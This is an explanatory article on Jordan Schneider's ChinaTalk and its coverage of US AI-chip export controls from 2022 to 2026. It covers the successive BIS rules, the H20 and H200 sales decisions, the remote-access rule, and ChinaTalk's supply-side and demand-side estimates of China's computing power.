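# Jordan Schneider and ChinaTalk on US-China AI competition and chip export controls

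## Who Jordan Schneider is and how ChinaTalk works

Jordan Schneider is an American analyst of China and technology. In 2017, as a graduate student in Beijing, he started the podcast that became ChinaTalk, now a newsletter, a podcast and a small think tank. It mainly covers US-China competition over artificial intelligence (AI), particularly the US rules that have restricted China's access to the chips that AI runs on since October 2022. US officials read the newsletter and appear on the podcast. Much of what ChinaTalk publishes comes from guests and staff analysts, whose views Schneider does not necessarily share.

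### From ancient history to Beijing

Schneider studied history at Yale, much of it Greek and Roman, and told The Browser's *Browser Interviews* that he took no Chinese classes at university. He then worked at the Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, and at Bridgewater, a hedge fund. A serious concussion in 2016 put him on medical leave for a year. In 2017, he told Sebastian Mallaby in *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* (2026), he applied for every fellowship he could find that would send him to Asia, and the Yenching Academy at Peking University offered him free graduate school. He took a master's degree in economics and stayed in China for three years. He has also worked for Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, and Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's profile *Jordan Schneider*.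 He is an adjunct fellow in the technology programme of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, according to its profile *Jordan Schneider*.

Schneider has no training in engineering or trade law, so he relies on guests who do for the details of chips and regulations. In ChinaTalk's *2021 Year in Review* (2021), he credited the historian Donald Kagan with teaching him at Yale to interrogate sources, and complained that the American debate on China lacked any systematic engagement with Chinese government documents. By his count, perhaps two dozen people outside the intelligence agencies could analyze such documents and did so publicly in English. He later ran a monthly club in which around fifty analysts read Communist Party texts together.

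ChinaTalk was originally called ChinaEconTalk. Its newsletter, according to DigiChina's profile *Jordan Schneider*, consisted of weekly translations of technology articles trending on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. The podcast also covered AI early on. When it joined the network of Sinica, an older China show, Sinica Podcast's *Introducing the ChinaEconTalk Podcast* announced a crossover episode about China's AI ambitions with Jeff Ding, who translates Chinese writing on the subject.

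ChinaTalk was a side job for Schneider for years. In 2021 advertising brought in about $100 an episode. In 2023 ChinaTalk applied for a grant on Manifund, a website where donors discuss applications in public. Schneider wrote in the application that ChinaTalk had a budget of $35,000 a year for the previous two years, 26,000 subscribers, and two editors who each worked about five hours a week. He first worked on ChinaTalk full time that year, and in *ChinaTalk 2023 in Perspective* he counted 80 episodes and 145 newsletters. In January 2025 ChinaTalk announced its first two full-time employees and a plan to grow into a proper think tank. *Our Year in Review*, which ChinaTalk published at the turn of 2026, reported more than 150 newsletters and about a hundred podcasts for 2025 and introduced four analysts: Lily Ottinger, Irene Zhang, Nick Corvino and Aqib Zakaria. By July 2026 Schneider spoke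 of "five or so researchers".

Subscriber numbers have risen just as fast, to 65,000 at the end of 2025 and past 75,000 by mid-2026. These are ChinaTalk's own figures, and they are not always consistent. According to the review, subscribers grew 60% in 2025, which implies about 41,000 at the start of the year, but ChinaTalk had announced 50,000 that January. The podcast has grown much less than the newsletter, from about 10,000 downloads an episode in 2021 to between 10,000 and 15,000 listens in 2025, including YouTube. Schneider compares ChinaTalk with much larger institutions, noting that the Council on Foreign Relations, Brookings and the Atlantic Council each have around 200,000 email subscribers after two decades of building their lists. The review doesn't state ChinaTalk's budget but describes it as much smaller than theirs.

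The claims of influence also come from ChinaTalk itself. In *What is ChinaTalk?*, Schneider told prospective advertisers that thousands of senior officials and business leaders rely on it, and that its readers "quite literally write the policies" on China. There is some outside support for its access to officials, but not for its effect on policy. Joel Becker, who gave money through Manifund, saw a private list of officials Schneider had briefed and found it impressive. Becker also asked publicly what policy changes ChinaTalk might have caused, along with a string of other questions. Schneider replied that he was not comfortable answering many of them in public and moved the conversation elsewhere.

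### What a chip export control is

An export control forbids a seller to send listed goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for AI chips. The main rule sets a ceiling on computing power, and a company that wants to sell China a chip above it has to apply for a licence. President Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, a chip from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) press briefing put the H200's performance at nine times the ceiling and six times that of the best chip then available to China.

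BIS also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled US goods without a licence. The telecoms and chip company Huawei has been on it since May 2019. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, so Washington can stop a plant in Taiwan from making certain chips for a Chinese customer. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company without publishing a rule, by sending it a private "is-informed" letter. Controls on shipments do not by themselves cover remote access, where a Chinese company rents time on chips in another country's data centre without importing them.

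These rules limit access to compute, the processing power available for AI. Developers need it to build a model (training) and to run the finished model for users (inference). Schneider told Mallaby that training takes far less compute than serving a model at scale, which is a large part of why he cares more about compute than about whose model is currently best. He argues that data and clever algorithms roughly even out between the two countries over time. A rival can also copy or steal a model, but it would still need the chips to run it for a whole economy.

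Chips, memory and chipmaking machines need separate rules because each gives China something different. A finished chip adds a fixed amount of compute and eventually becomes outdated. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory chips stacked beside the processor, supplies data fast enough to keep an AI chip busy. A Chinese firm that can obtain processors but no HBM cannot build a competitive AI chip. A chipmaking machine can help produce chips for years. A ban on finished chips alone would leave China free to buy parts and tools and make its own chips. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell some AI chips to China again in 2025, ChinaTalk brought on Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, and Lennart Heim of RAND to explain, among other things, why selling memory and equipment might matter even more. A guest on ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* wanted to go further and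 also control the machines' components and servicing.

### The formats and their limits

ChinaTalk's quickest product is the "emergency pod", an episode that Schneider records within hours or days of a news event. He released ten in 2025, twice as many as the year before, and most dealt with export controls or tariffs. He was already doing this in October 2022, when he interviewed the trade lawyer Kevin Wolf to establish what the dense text of the first big chip rule required, and published the interview within four days of the rule. For a later rule on who may build data centres, he brought together Heim, Miller, the chip-policy specialist Jimmy Goodrich and Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis.

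An hour with such people is a good way to learn what a rule covers and where its gaps are. It cannot show whether the rule works, because nobody has yet complied with or evaded it. Anything the guests say about its effects is a forecast. Sometimes the text of the rule is not even public. In *Emergency Pod*, from June 2026, Schneider (2026) discussed an is-informed letter that had restricted foreign access to the US company Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, which then went offline. The letter was private, so Schneider could only describe what had "apparently" triggered it.

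The long interviews show how policymakers reason, or how they want others to think they reason. Schneider's approach is friendly. He had noticed that when other hosts attacked Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, over Gaza and Ukraine, Sullivan spent the hour defending himself, so in his own interview Schneider asked what doing the job was like. This approach suits listeners who want to know how decisions are made better than those who want to hear them challenged. People inside China are harder to book. In 2021 Schneider had one guest based on the mainland; most Chinese academics did not answer him, and several who had agreed backed out. Access has improved a little since then, at least to companies. In November 2025 ChinaTalk published an interview with Zixuan Li of the Chinese AI lab Z.ai.

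Translations make up for some of this. They let readers without Chinese see what officials, founders and engineers tell a Chinese audience, which is often blunter than what they tell foreigners. ChinaTalk's *The 20 Most Interesting Ideas We've Found in 2026* (2026), for example, includes a panel of leading Chinese AI developers who were gloomy about catching up. But the people translated are still speaking publicly in a country with censorship, and an editor in America chose their words from a great mass of material.

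Staff estimates are the newest and most ambitious format. In 2026 Zakaria and Corvino estimated China's total compute in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the peak arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. They published their calculations, so readers can change an assumption and see how the total changes. But the people who know some of the inputs, especially the number of smuggled chips, have strong reasons to hide them. The analysts also travel. Ottinger spent ten days touring Chinese AI labs, which gives a sense of those labs but proves little about the industry as a whole.

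Schneider defends ChinaTalk's speed. He argues that think tanks write long reports because funders pay for them, and that in this field the reports no longer matter by the time they are finished. The drawback is that a very small staff does almost all the checking. *Lawfare*, the national security law site, redistributes the podcast but says it exercises no editorial control over it.

### Money and guests

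ChinaTalk has income from subscriptions, advertising, corporate sponsors and philanthropy. In January 2025 it thanked Emergent Ventures, Schmidt Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. It also discloses past grants from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, and from Anthropic itself. The Anthropic grant is awkward because the company argues for strict chip controls on security grounds but also benefits from them commercially. It sells access to its models, and Schneider told Mallaby that good Chinese models that anyone can download are a significant long-term threat to that business, so controls that hold back Chinese labs help Anthropic. Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, have both been on the show. Schneider did at least raise an uncomfortable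 subject with Amodei, since the topics listed for the interview include whether export controls conflict with the belief that AI will benefit humanity broadly (Schneider, 2025, *ChinaTalk*).

Schneider says he accepts only unrestricted funding as a safeguard, and that this has limited hiring. He seems to have been a little less strict in practice. An older version of his About page offered advertisers "sponsored content and paid interviews" where the fit was right. Tarbell, which funds journalism about AI, has paid for a fellow to spend a year at ChinaTalk, as that fellow explained in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025). A Tarbell grant also supported a long article on AI in Chinese schools, which was unrelated to chips.

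Becker's comments on Manifund are the fullest outside assessment of whether ChinaTalk deserves donations. He wondered whether Schneider had real expertise, and noted that donors in the effective altruism movement were scared of anything resembling an AI race. A call with Schneider and the opinions of two people he trusted persuaded him. One was a China expert who had once been mildly sceptical of Schneider's technical knowledge. Becker concluded that Schneider was pushing for better information, not for racing, and offered $10,000. He later added $5,000, though he said he had become "more bearish". Much of his evidence was private, so other readers cannot check it.

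The guests lean the same way as Anthropic. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official who returns often, discussed signs that the controls are working. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* about the H200, Dmitri Alperovitch called the decision to sell it "unbelievably shortsighted". Schneider's explanation, in the show notes to PodRocket's *Jordan Schneider, Host of China Talk, on AI Race*, is that expert consensus opposes selling advanced chips to China. Phenomenal World (2025) partly supports this, describing a letter in which security experts and officials from the first Trump administration condemned an earlier reversal of the same kind. But those are security specialists, and Schneider will keep hearing their consensus because he draws his chip guests largely from their field.

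Critics of the controls include Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argues that America is better off if China depends on US-designed chips. Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter controls deepen the scarcity that drives Chinese firms to acquire AI capabilities by other means. ChinaTalk has given such views some room. In November 2022, a month after the first rule, Schneider (2022) interviewed Emily Weinstein and Tim Hwang of Georgetown University, who questioned whether the government knew what it wanted from controls and discussed what earlier ones had cost American industries. Schneider went through the arguments on both sides in the *EMERGENCY POD* about the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and during the H200 episode he invited Huang to come and make his case.

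In a 2026 staff article, Zakaria also broke with the hawks by proposing to let US companies buy ordinary Chinese memory chips, or DRAM, and he invited readers to tell him he was wrong. He reasoned that factories busy making DRAM for American customers would have less capacity for HBM, the memory used in AI chips. He still shares the hawks' aim of keeping AI memory scarce in China.

Readers have complained from other directions. In comments to ChinaTalk on the chip sales, one asked why so much of the criticism fell on Nvidia and so little on Trump, and another thought selling chips to China was a good idea. Schneider addressed bias most plainly in 2021, when he wrote that he did not have "much of an agenda" on US-China relations, was "pretty ecumenical" about guests, and wanted analysis to start from facts rather than an ideological conclusion. ChinaTalk has since become more open about its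 positions, and in mid-2026 it told readers in its own voice that "Export controls are working". The belief behind that position seems to predate the grants. Schneider recalls conversations from about 2021 on compute as what would matter in the long run, and in 2023 he still reported no outside funding.

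## How ChinaTalk judged US chip rules, 2022 to 2026

ChinaTalk supports export controls, but it has criticised most of the rules that implement them. Schneider usually complains that Washington acts late and leaves gaps that Chinese buyers soon find.

### The first two rules

BIS issued its first big chip rule on 7 October 2022. It required sellers to get a licence to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them, or certain chipmaking machines. The rule also limited what Americans could do to help produce advanced chips in China, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

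In 2022, Schneider introduced ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* by asking whether the new rule would stop China from making chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation, whether that was worth attempting, and what the US would give up by acting without allies. Two years later, in a conversation published in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), he called the 2022 rule "excellent" and prescient, since it came out before ChatGPT.

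By then SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was producing 7-nanometre chips, which answered his first question, though a shortage of equipment kept it from making as many as it wanted. Sales of chipmaking machines to China had also risen. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Schneider that China's share of the big equipment makers' sales had gone from about 30% to the high 40s as buyers realised how much they could still get. Greg Allen of CSIS added that much of this was stockpiling, and that some Chinese customers were buying machines faster than they could install them.

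The October 2023 revision changed the thresholds for chips and machines and put more Chinese firms on the Entity List, according to The China Project's *The latest U.S. chip export controls*. It also extended the chip ban to Chinese companies operating outside China. Schneider later judged that the revision was overdue but had dealt with the major loopholes, especially for AI chips. That judgment was generous, because within months Nvidia was selling China the H20, which it had designed to fall just below the new limits.

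### December 2024: a C+

The rule of 2 December 2024 banned sales of most high-bandwidth memory to China, which earlier rules had not restricted. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced chipmaking machines. This brought any such machine under US law if it contained a chip made with US equipment, as nearly all do. BIS also added many Chinese companies to the Entity List, chiefly chip factories that it thought might pass equipment to Huawei or SMIC. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* described the rule's stated aim, to "impair" China's production of advanced chips, as remarkably candid.

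Schneider recorded his response with Patel and Allen the same day and warned that it was provisional. He gave the rule a C+. He said it contained real improvements, but the delay had done great harm and officials had conceded far too much to industry. He considered good export controls relatively easy to design, because Washington could write the rule and enforce it with billion-dollar fines. He thought it could have used its legal reach to force Japanese and Dutch toolmakers to comply, instead of spending a year negotiating with their governments.

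His guests listed the gaps in the rule. It exempted shipments from Japan and the Netherlands because those countries had their own controls. It seemed to cover whole machines but not their subsystems, unless the buyer was on the Entity List. Chhabra later wanted that gap closed. CXMT, China's main memory maker and the country's largest buyer of chipmaking equipment, stayed off the list even though its subsidiary was about a year from producing high-bandwidth memory. According to Patel, CXMT had got round an earlier 18-nanometre limit by relabelling its 17-nanometre process as 18.5.

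Allen was more forgiving than Schneider. He thought the rule was much stronger than its predecessor and blamed the delays on the number of parties that had to agree to 200 pages of text. Schneider had predicted that the one-month grace period before the memory ban took effect would fill planes to China with memory over the holidays. Patel defended the grace period, saying sellers needed time to deal with their stock of an older type of memory that Nvidia no longer wanted.

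On memory, the C+ now looks harsh. In August 2025 Lennart Heim of RAND told ChinaTalk that China was struggling to obtain high-bandwidth memory and could not yet make enough of its own. Smuggling continued, but Beijing was reportedly asking for relief from the memory ban in trade talks, which suggests that the ban was hurting China.

### The rule nobody enforced

In January 2025, at the end of Biden's term, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule that later replaced it, says the diffusion rule created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and also covered the trained parameters of some AI models. ChinaTalk seems to have warmed to Biden's last-minute rulemaking. That week Schneider and Lily Ottinger wrote about companion rules on chip factories and memory,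 under a subheading that teased those who had said "Sleepy Joe" couldn't get anything done.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. Fudan University noted that BIS considered another chip rule in the meantime and withdrew it.

In June 2026 Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the delay had opened a gap in the chip rules. The diffusion rule required a licence for AI chips everywhere, so its drafters had deleted an older, now redundant clause about Chinese companies abroad. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, the text no longer plainly forbade selling Nvidia's best chips to, for example, a Malaysian subsidiary of Tencent. Some companies concluded that such sales were legal, and BIS issued emergency guidance on a Sunday to stop them. The government could not know how many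 chips had been exported, because sellers who need no licence do not have to report their sales. Schneider called it "a bureaucratic screwup". McGuire, who had worked on the policy in Biden's White House, blamed the failure to enforce or replace the rule, though his own administration had deleted the clause.

### The H20 and the H200

The 2023 limits did not cover memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. Nvidia made the H20 about seven times slower at arithmetic than the H100 but gave it six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, one more than the H100 had. Heim said the H20 could read 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.2 for Huawei's best AI chip, the Ascend 910C.

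This matters because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If these take up 80 gigabytes, the H20 can read them in 20 milliseconds, so it can produce at most 50 tokens a second for a single user. The Ascend needs 25 milliseconds and can produce at most 40. Faster arithmetic would not help much. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains that a processor with too little bandwidth often sits idle waiting for data. Training processes large amounts of text at once and depends much more on arithmetic, so the H20 was weak for training models but very good for running them. It became more useful after its release, as newer models began to generate long chains of reasoning before answering.

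On 7 March 2025 ChinaTalk published *Ban the H20*, a guest post by Venkat Somala, who had worked for the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Somala argued that US controls concentrated on training hardware and neglected inference, where China was already efficient and its scattered data centres were less of a handicap. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned in *The H20 Problem* that over 1.3 million H20s worth more than $16 billion were about to go to Chinese companies. It added that Tencent had already installed some in a facility used for training a large model, so the chip could still be used for training, though it was relatively weak at it.

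In April the administration banned H20 sales by is-informed letter. Nvidia expected to lose about $5.5 billion, according to Radio Free Asia's *US hits China with export restrictions on chips used for DeepSeek* (2025). Heim recalled that many Biden officials had already wanted to act, and Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes a camp of analysts who concluded from DeepSeek's success that controls should cover inference chips, so ChinaTalk should not be credited with the ban. ChinaTalk's *Trump's Semis Trade Policy* soon examined the ban's loopholes.

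The ban lasted about three months. On 15 July the administration agreed to let sales resume, and in August Trump said that the government would take 15% of the revenue. He called the H20 obsolete and said that Huawei had a similar chip. Heim replied that Nvidia might sell China a million H20s, five times the 200,000 Ascends that officials estimated Huawei would make in 2025. Schneider objected that Trump had asked Beijing for nothing in return. He suggested that the money could at least pay for drones for Taiwan or for more enforcement at BIS.

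Chinese agencies and state television then warned that the chips might contain backdoors. Chris Miller offered three possible motives: genuine fear, a wish to steer buyers to Huawei, and a wish to pressure Nvidia into lobbying Washington. Schneider thought Chinese ministries might disagree with one another, as American agencies do. He also noticed that the warnings helped the case for selling the chips, since people on Twitter were arguing that America should sell China whatever it claimed not to want.

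In January 2026 BIS allowed sales of the far more powerful H200 under case-by-case licences, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. ChinaTalk had already aired Dmitri Alperovitch's attack on the decision. The feared surge in chip sales was slow to come. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were still not moving.

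### June 2026: controls on a model

The letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June came three days after Anthropic released the model. It applied even to foreigners living in the US, presumably including some of Anthropic's own staff, so the company would have had to verify every user's nationality. The apparent cause was a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that Amazon's chief executive had raised with the administration.

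McGuire objected to regulating powerful models overnight with no published standard, not to regulating them at all. He pointed out that Canadians could not use the model while loopholes let the chips behind such models reach China. Schneider had some sympathy for the officials. He said that a government knows what a fighter jet can do years before it decides who may buy one, but no team of testers can find everything that millions of users will get a model to do.

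McGuire also said that even after the Sunday guidance, a front company in Malaysia could send an advanced AI chip design to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and have the chip made for a Chinese customer. He wanted BIS to close that gap and to require licences for chips going to Malaysia and Singapore.

### The November 2026 rule

He got both five months later, in a rule that BIS released in mid-November 2026. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-headquartered buyers. It also tightens the checks on chip designs sent to manufacturers such as TSMC and rescinds most of the diffusion rule.

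Its main target is remote access. According to Morrison Foerster, a seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the limit is about 750 of them. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting chips between buildings. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

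The rule appeared during a scandal. News reports alleged that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy who ran one of Nvidia's customers. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Huang told Congress he had not believed she was a spy and that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. He lost his job and got it back 11 days later. The scandal may have hastened the rule but did not cause it, since *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) had reported in August that Washington was considering such limits.

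BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said BIS had always written its own rules before. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (Wang, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, still keeps wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards.

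Schneider recorded an emergency episode the same day with McGuire and Julian Gewirtz, who also served on Biden's National Security Council. ChinaTalk estimated that the cloud loophole supplied two-fifths of China's AI compute. In his episode notes, Schneider called the rule's main gap "the Northern Virginia problem". The rule covers exports, so Chinese companies could move their rented compute from Malaysia to data centres near Washington. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had found in May that such rentals were legal even inside the US.

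The gap's importance is less clear. In August 2025 Heim had recommended renting compute to China instead of selling it chips, because an American cloud company can cut off a customer, while chips can't be recalled once sold. By that reasoning, a move to Virginia would give Washington more control over China's compute, though it would still train and run Chinese models.

In his notes, Schneider also asked whether Trump would hold firm when he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Trump did, at least at first. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) described the meeting as warm but unable to settle the dispute over chips. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders. But on 24 November it extended a pause on its restrictions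 on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), Beijing was waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

McGuire had predicted in June that China couldn't really complain about licences aimed at smuggling routes. China did complain, but it had not retaliated as of late November. On 4 December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) argued in *No Red Flags* that the old status quo would not return even with Huang reinstated, and they expected Congress to add more controls. Patel is a frequent ChinaTalk guest, so their view is hardly independent.

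Schneider has asked for enforcement since 2024. In his November notes, he wrote that export controls need their "BNP Paribas moment", a reference to the French bank that paid the US almost $9 billion in 2014 for breaking sanctions.

### The case for controls and the case against

In December 2024, Schneider argued that the US is in strategic competition with China and that chips and AI will shape the century. Of the three things AI needs (data, algorithms and hardware), he said hardware gives democracies the best chance of a lasting advantage, which only aggressive government intervention can preserve.

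In an interview with ChinaTalk in autumn 2025, McGuire gave the best evidence for the third step. He compared Huawei's and Nvidia's published product plans, multiplying the quality of each company's chips by the quantity. Huawei planned no chip better than its current best until late 2027, and by then Nvidia's newest would be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. If Nvidia made 7 to 8 million chips that year, Huawei would need about 200 million to match it. Even on assumptions that McGuire considered generous, making that many would take 11 million silicon wafers, when TSMC's entire output was 17 million a year.

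McGuire's calculation assumes that each company makes only its best chip, which he admitted was probably wrong, and estimates of Huawei's output varied widely. But the gap is so large that even a tenfold error would leave Huawei far behind. Huawei's history also supports his argument. In 2019 it designed an AI chip that was, on paper, the most powerful in the world, and TSMC made it. After US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC, Huawei produced no AI chips until 2024. Schneider found all this "very compelling", though a year earlier he had said that the controls were failing to slow China's progress in chipmaking.

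He also connects controls with AI safety. In June 2026 he admitted that he had "spent a while not believing" in self-improving AI, and said he was growing more pessimistic that regulators could keep up. He wanted defenders to have time with each new model before criminals and hostile states caught up. McGuire linked this to China, arguing that a country with a large lead can regulate carefully and has room for mistakes, while one in a close race will rush. His argument is sound, but a lead does not make a government use the time well. The US was ahead when it took Fable offline, and McGuire himself compared the administration to a student who starts an assignment the night before.

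Huang's argument for keeping China dependent on US chips has support in the administration. Lutnick spoke of getting China addicted to American technology, so that developers would keep using Nvidia's software and Huawei would lose customers. Heim replied that Chinese firms were already buying Ascends as insurance, and that switching software took a one-time effort, as it had for Google when it moved to its own chips. He added that Volkswagen's long success in China had not stopped the carmaker BYD. Schneider doubted that selling weaker chips was harmless. He argued that Chinese companies would spend billions on them because the chips served their AI ambitions.

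Another objection is that controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency by giving Tencent and Alibaba the same interest as Huawei in a domestic chip supply. Heim partly agreed. He thought earlier US policy had in effect pushed Huawei to make its own chips, and he saw no way to reverse this. But he considered self-sufficiency an existential priority for Beijing whatever Washington did, and he expected smartphones to keep driving progress at Chinese factories anyway. ChinaTalk itself complained in 2024 that controls imposed piece by piece give China time to replace each part in turn. If so, the objection applies most to slow, partial controls, which are mostly what the US has imposed.

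Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, has argued that China is less likely to invade Taiwan if it depends on chips made there. Schneider guessed that AI chips would rank about twelfth among a Chinese leader's concerns, well behind the state of the army and America's willingness to fight. Miller noted that SMIC still used scarce capacity for smartphone chips, which a country would not do if it were convinced that AI would decide the future. Most Chinese companies can also still have ordinary chips made at TSMC. Schneider added that a large American lead might deter an attack. These replies are hard to reconcile with Schneider's second step, because if AI will shape the century, Beijing will eventually notice and give AI chips more weight.

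Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, which Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds published on 2 December 2026, offers an outside test of Schneider's case, although he once worked at the firm. Like McGuire, they put self-improving AI at the centre of the debate. They compare a transactional approach, in which Washington trades controls for other things, with robust enforcement, and consider a middle path more likely than either. That would be awkward for Schneider, whose case depends on firm enforcement. The rule he marked down in 2024 was also a compromise, and it left China time to stockpile.

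## Counting China's computing power

How much harm stricter enforcement would do to China depends on how much compute it already has and where it gets it. In spring 2026, two ChinaTalk analysts tried to find out. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up the chips that Chinese companies could have obtained. The next day, Nick Corvino worked backwards from what those companies use AI for. They compared results only after both had finished, and each had arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e).

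### Adding up the chips

To convert a chip to H100e, Zakaria divided its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. On this scale, Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.77 of an H100, and Nvidia's H20 as 0.15. The unit leaves out memory and software, so it is a poor guide to inference. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, far more than any other chip in the count, but they add only 224,000 H100e. Zakaria thinks the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running models. If each H20 counted as one H100, his total would be about 4.1 million.

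He is 90% confident that the true figures lie within these ranges:

| How China gets the compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

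The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD have to publish accounts. Huawei made more than three-quarters of the Chinese compute, though nobody outside China has properly tested whether its chips reach their advertised speed. Zakaria made no allowance for chips that have burned out.

He had few records of smuggling and remote access, so he used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate them. He gave each unknown a range of plausible values, and a computer picked a random value for each and calculated the total, repeating this 200,000 times. His central estimate is the median total, and his range covers the middle 90% of totals.

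Zakaria modelled his smuggling simulation on one that CNAS, the think tank where Schneider is a fellow, had used for 2024. In each run, CNAS multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sold. A run with 70 sellers and 2,000 chips each, for example, would give 140,000 chips, CNAS's central estimate. Zakaria treated this as 140,000 H100e for 2024 and added 312,000 from his own simulation of 2025. His 2025 figure had been 240,000, but he raised it by 30% after news broke of an alleged plot by Supermicro executives to sell China about $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

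Zakaria's estimate of remote access relied most on a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, developed together. He added ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. He then multiplied the result by a factor, which can only be a guess, to allow for undiscovered rentals.

His range for the total runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones. That is cautious, because the total would fall outside it only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, some will cancel out and a 90% range should be narrower.

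The research group Epoch AI, which supplied much of Zakaria's data on legal sales and Huawei, soon made its own estimate of smuggling. *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's researchers estimated both how many chips leave legal supply chains and how many appear on the Chinese market. They think more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s. They also put CNAS's 2024 chips at only 103,000 H100e, since about a third were older A100s, so Zakaria's conversion of that count was too high. But their own central estimate for 2024 is 159,000 H100e, above his 140,000, and his total may well be too low. In December 2026 Nanos and colleagues estimated that the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China amounted to more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. They noted that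 China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending it, though part of that gap is ordinary servers, which the controls do not cover.

### Working back from demand

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Corvino estimated that inference for Chinese AI services requires 237,000 H100e running around the clock. The largest item, at 50,000, is AI that businesses build into their own products and operations. To estimate it, Corvino started with OpenAI's disclosure of roughly how many of its customers use more than 10 billion and more than 1 trillion tokens a year, and calculated that those customers need at least 41,000 H100e. He then guessed the rest of American business demand and assumed that China's demand was 40% of the American total. He was least sure of the 45,000 he allowed for surveillance, military and industrial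 systems.

His figure for casual users looks too low. He estimated that 300 million of them, at about 1,000 tokens a day each, need only 1,000 H100e in total. At the rate he used for businesses, 0.8 million tokens an hour for each H100e, they would need nearly 16,000. Models that need less computing power might explain some of the difference. The correction would add only about 5% to his final total, because his later assumptions affect it much more.

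Chips that serve users are idle some of the time, because demand falls at night and companies keep spare capacity for busy periods. Corvino assumed these chips work 55% of the time, so China needs about 431,000 H100e installed for inference.

For training, he started with the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had disclosed for one model, raised that by half because he thinks Chinese labs understate their use, and scaled the result up to 298 million H100e-hours a year for the whole country. He assumed that a training cluster runs for four months a year at 80% utilisation, or 2,336 useful hours per chip. Dividing the total by those hours gives about 128,000 H100e.

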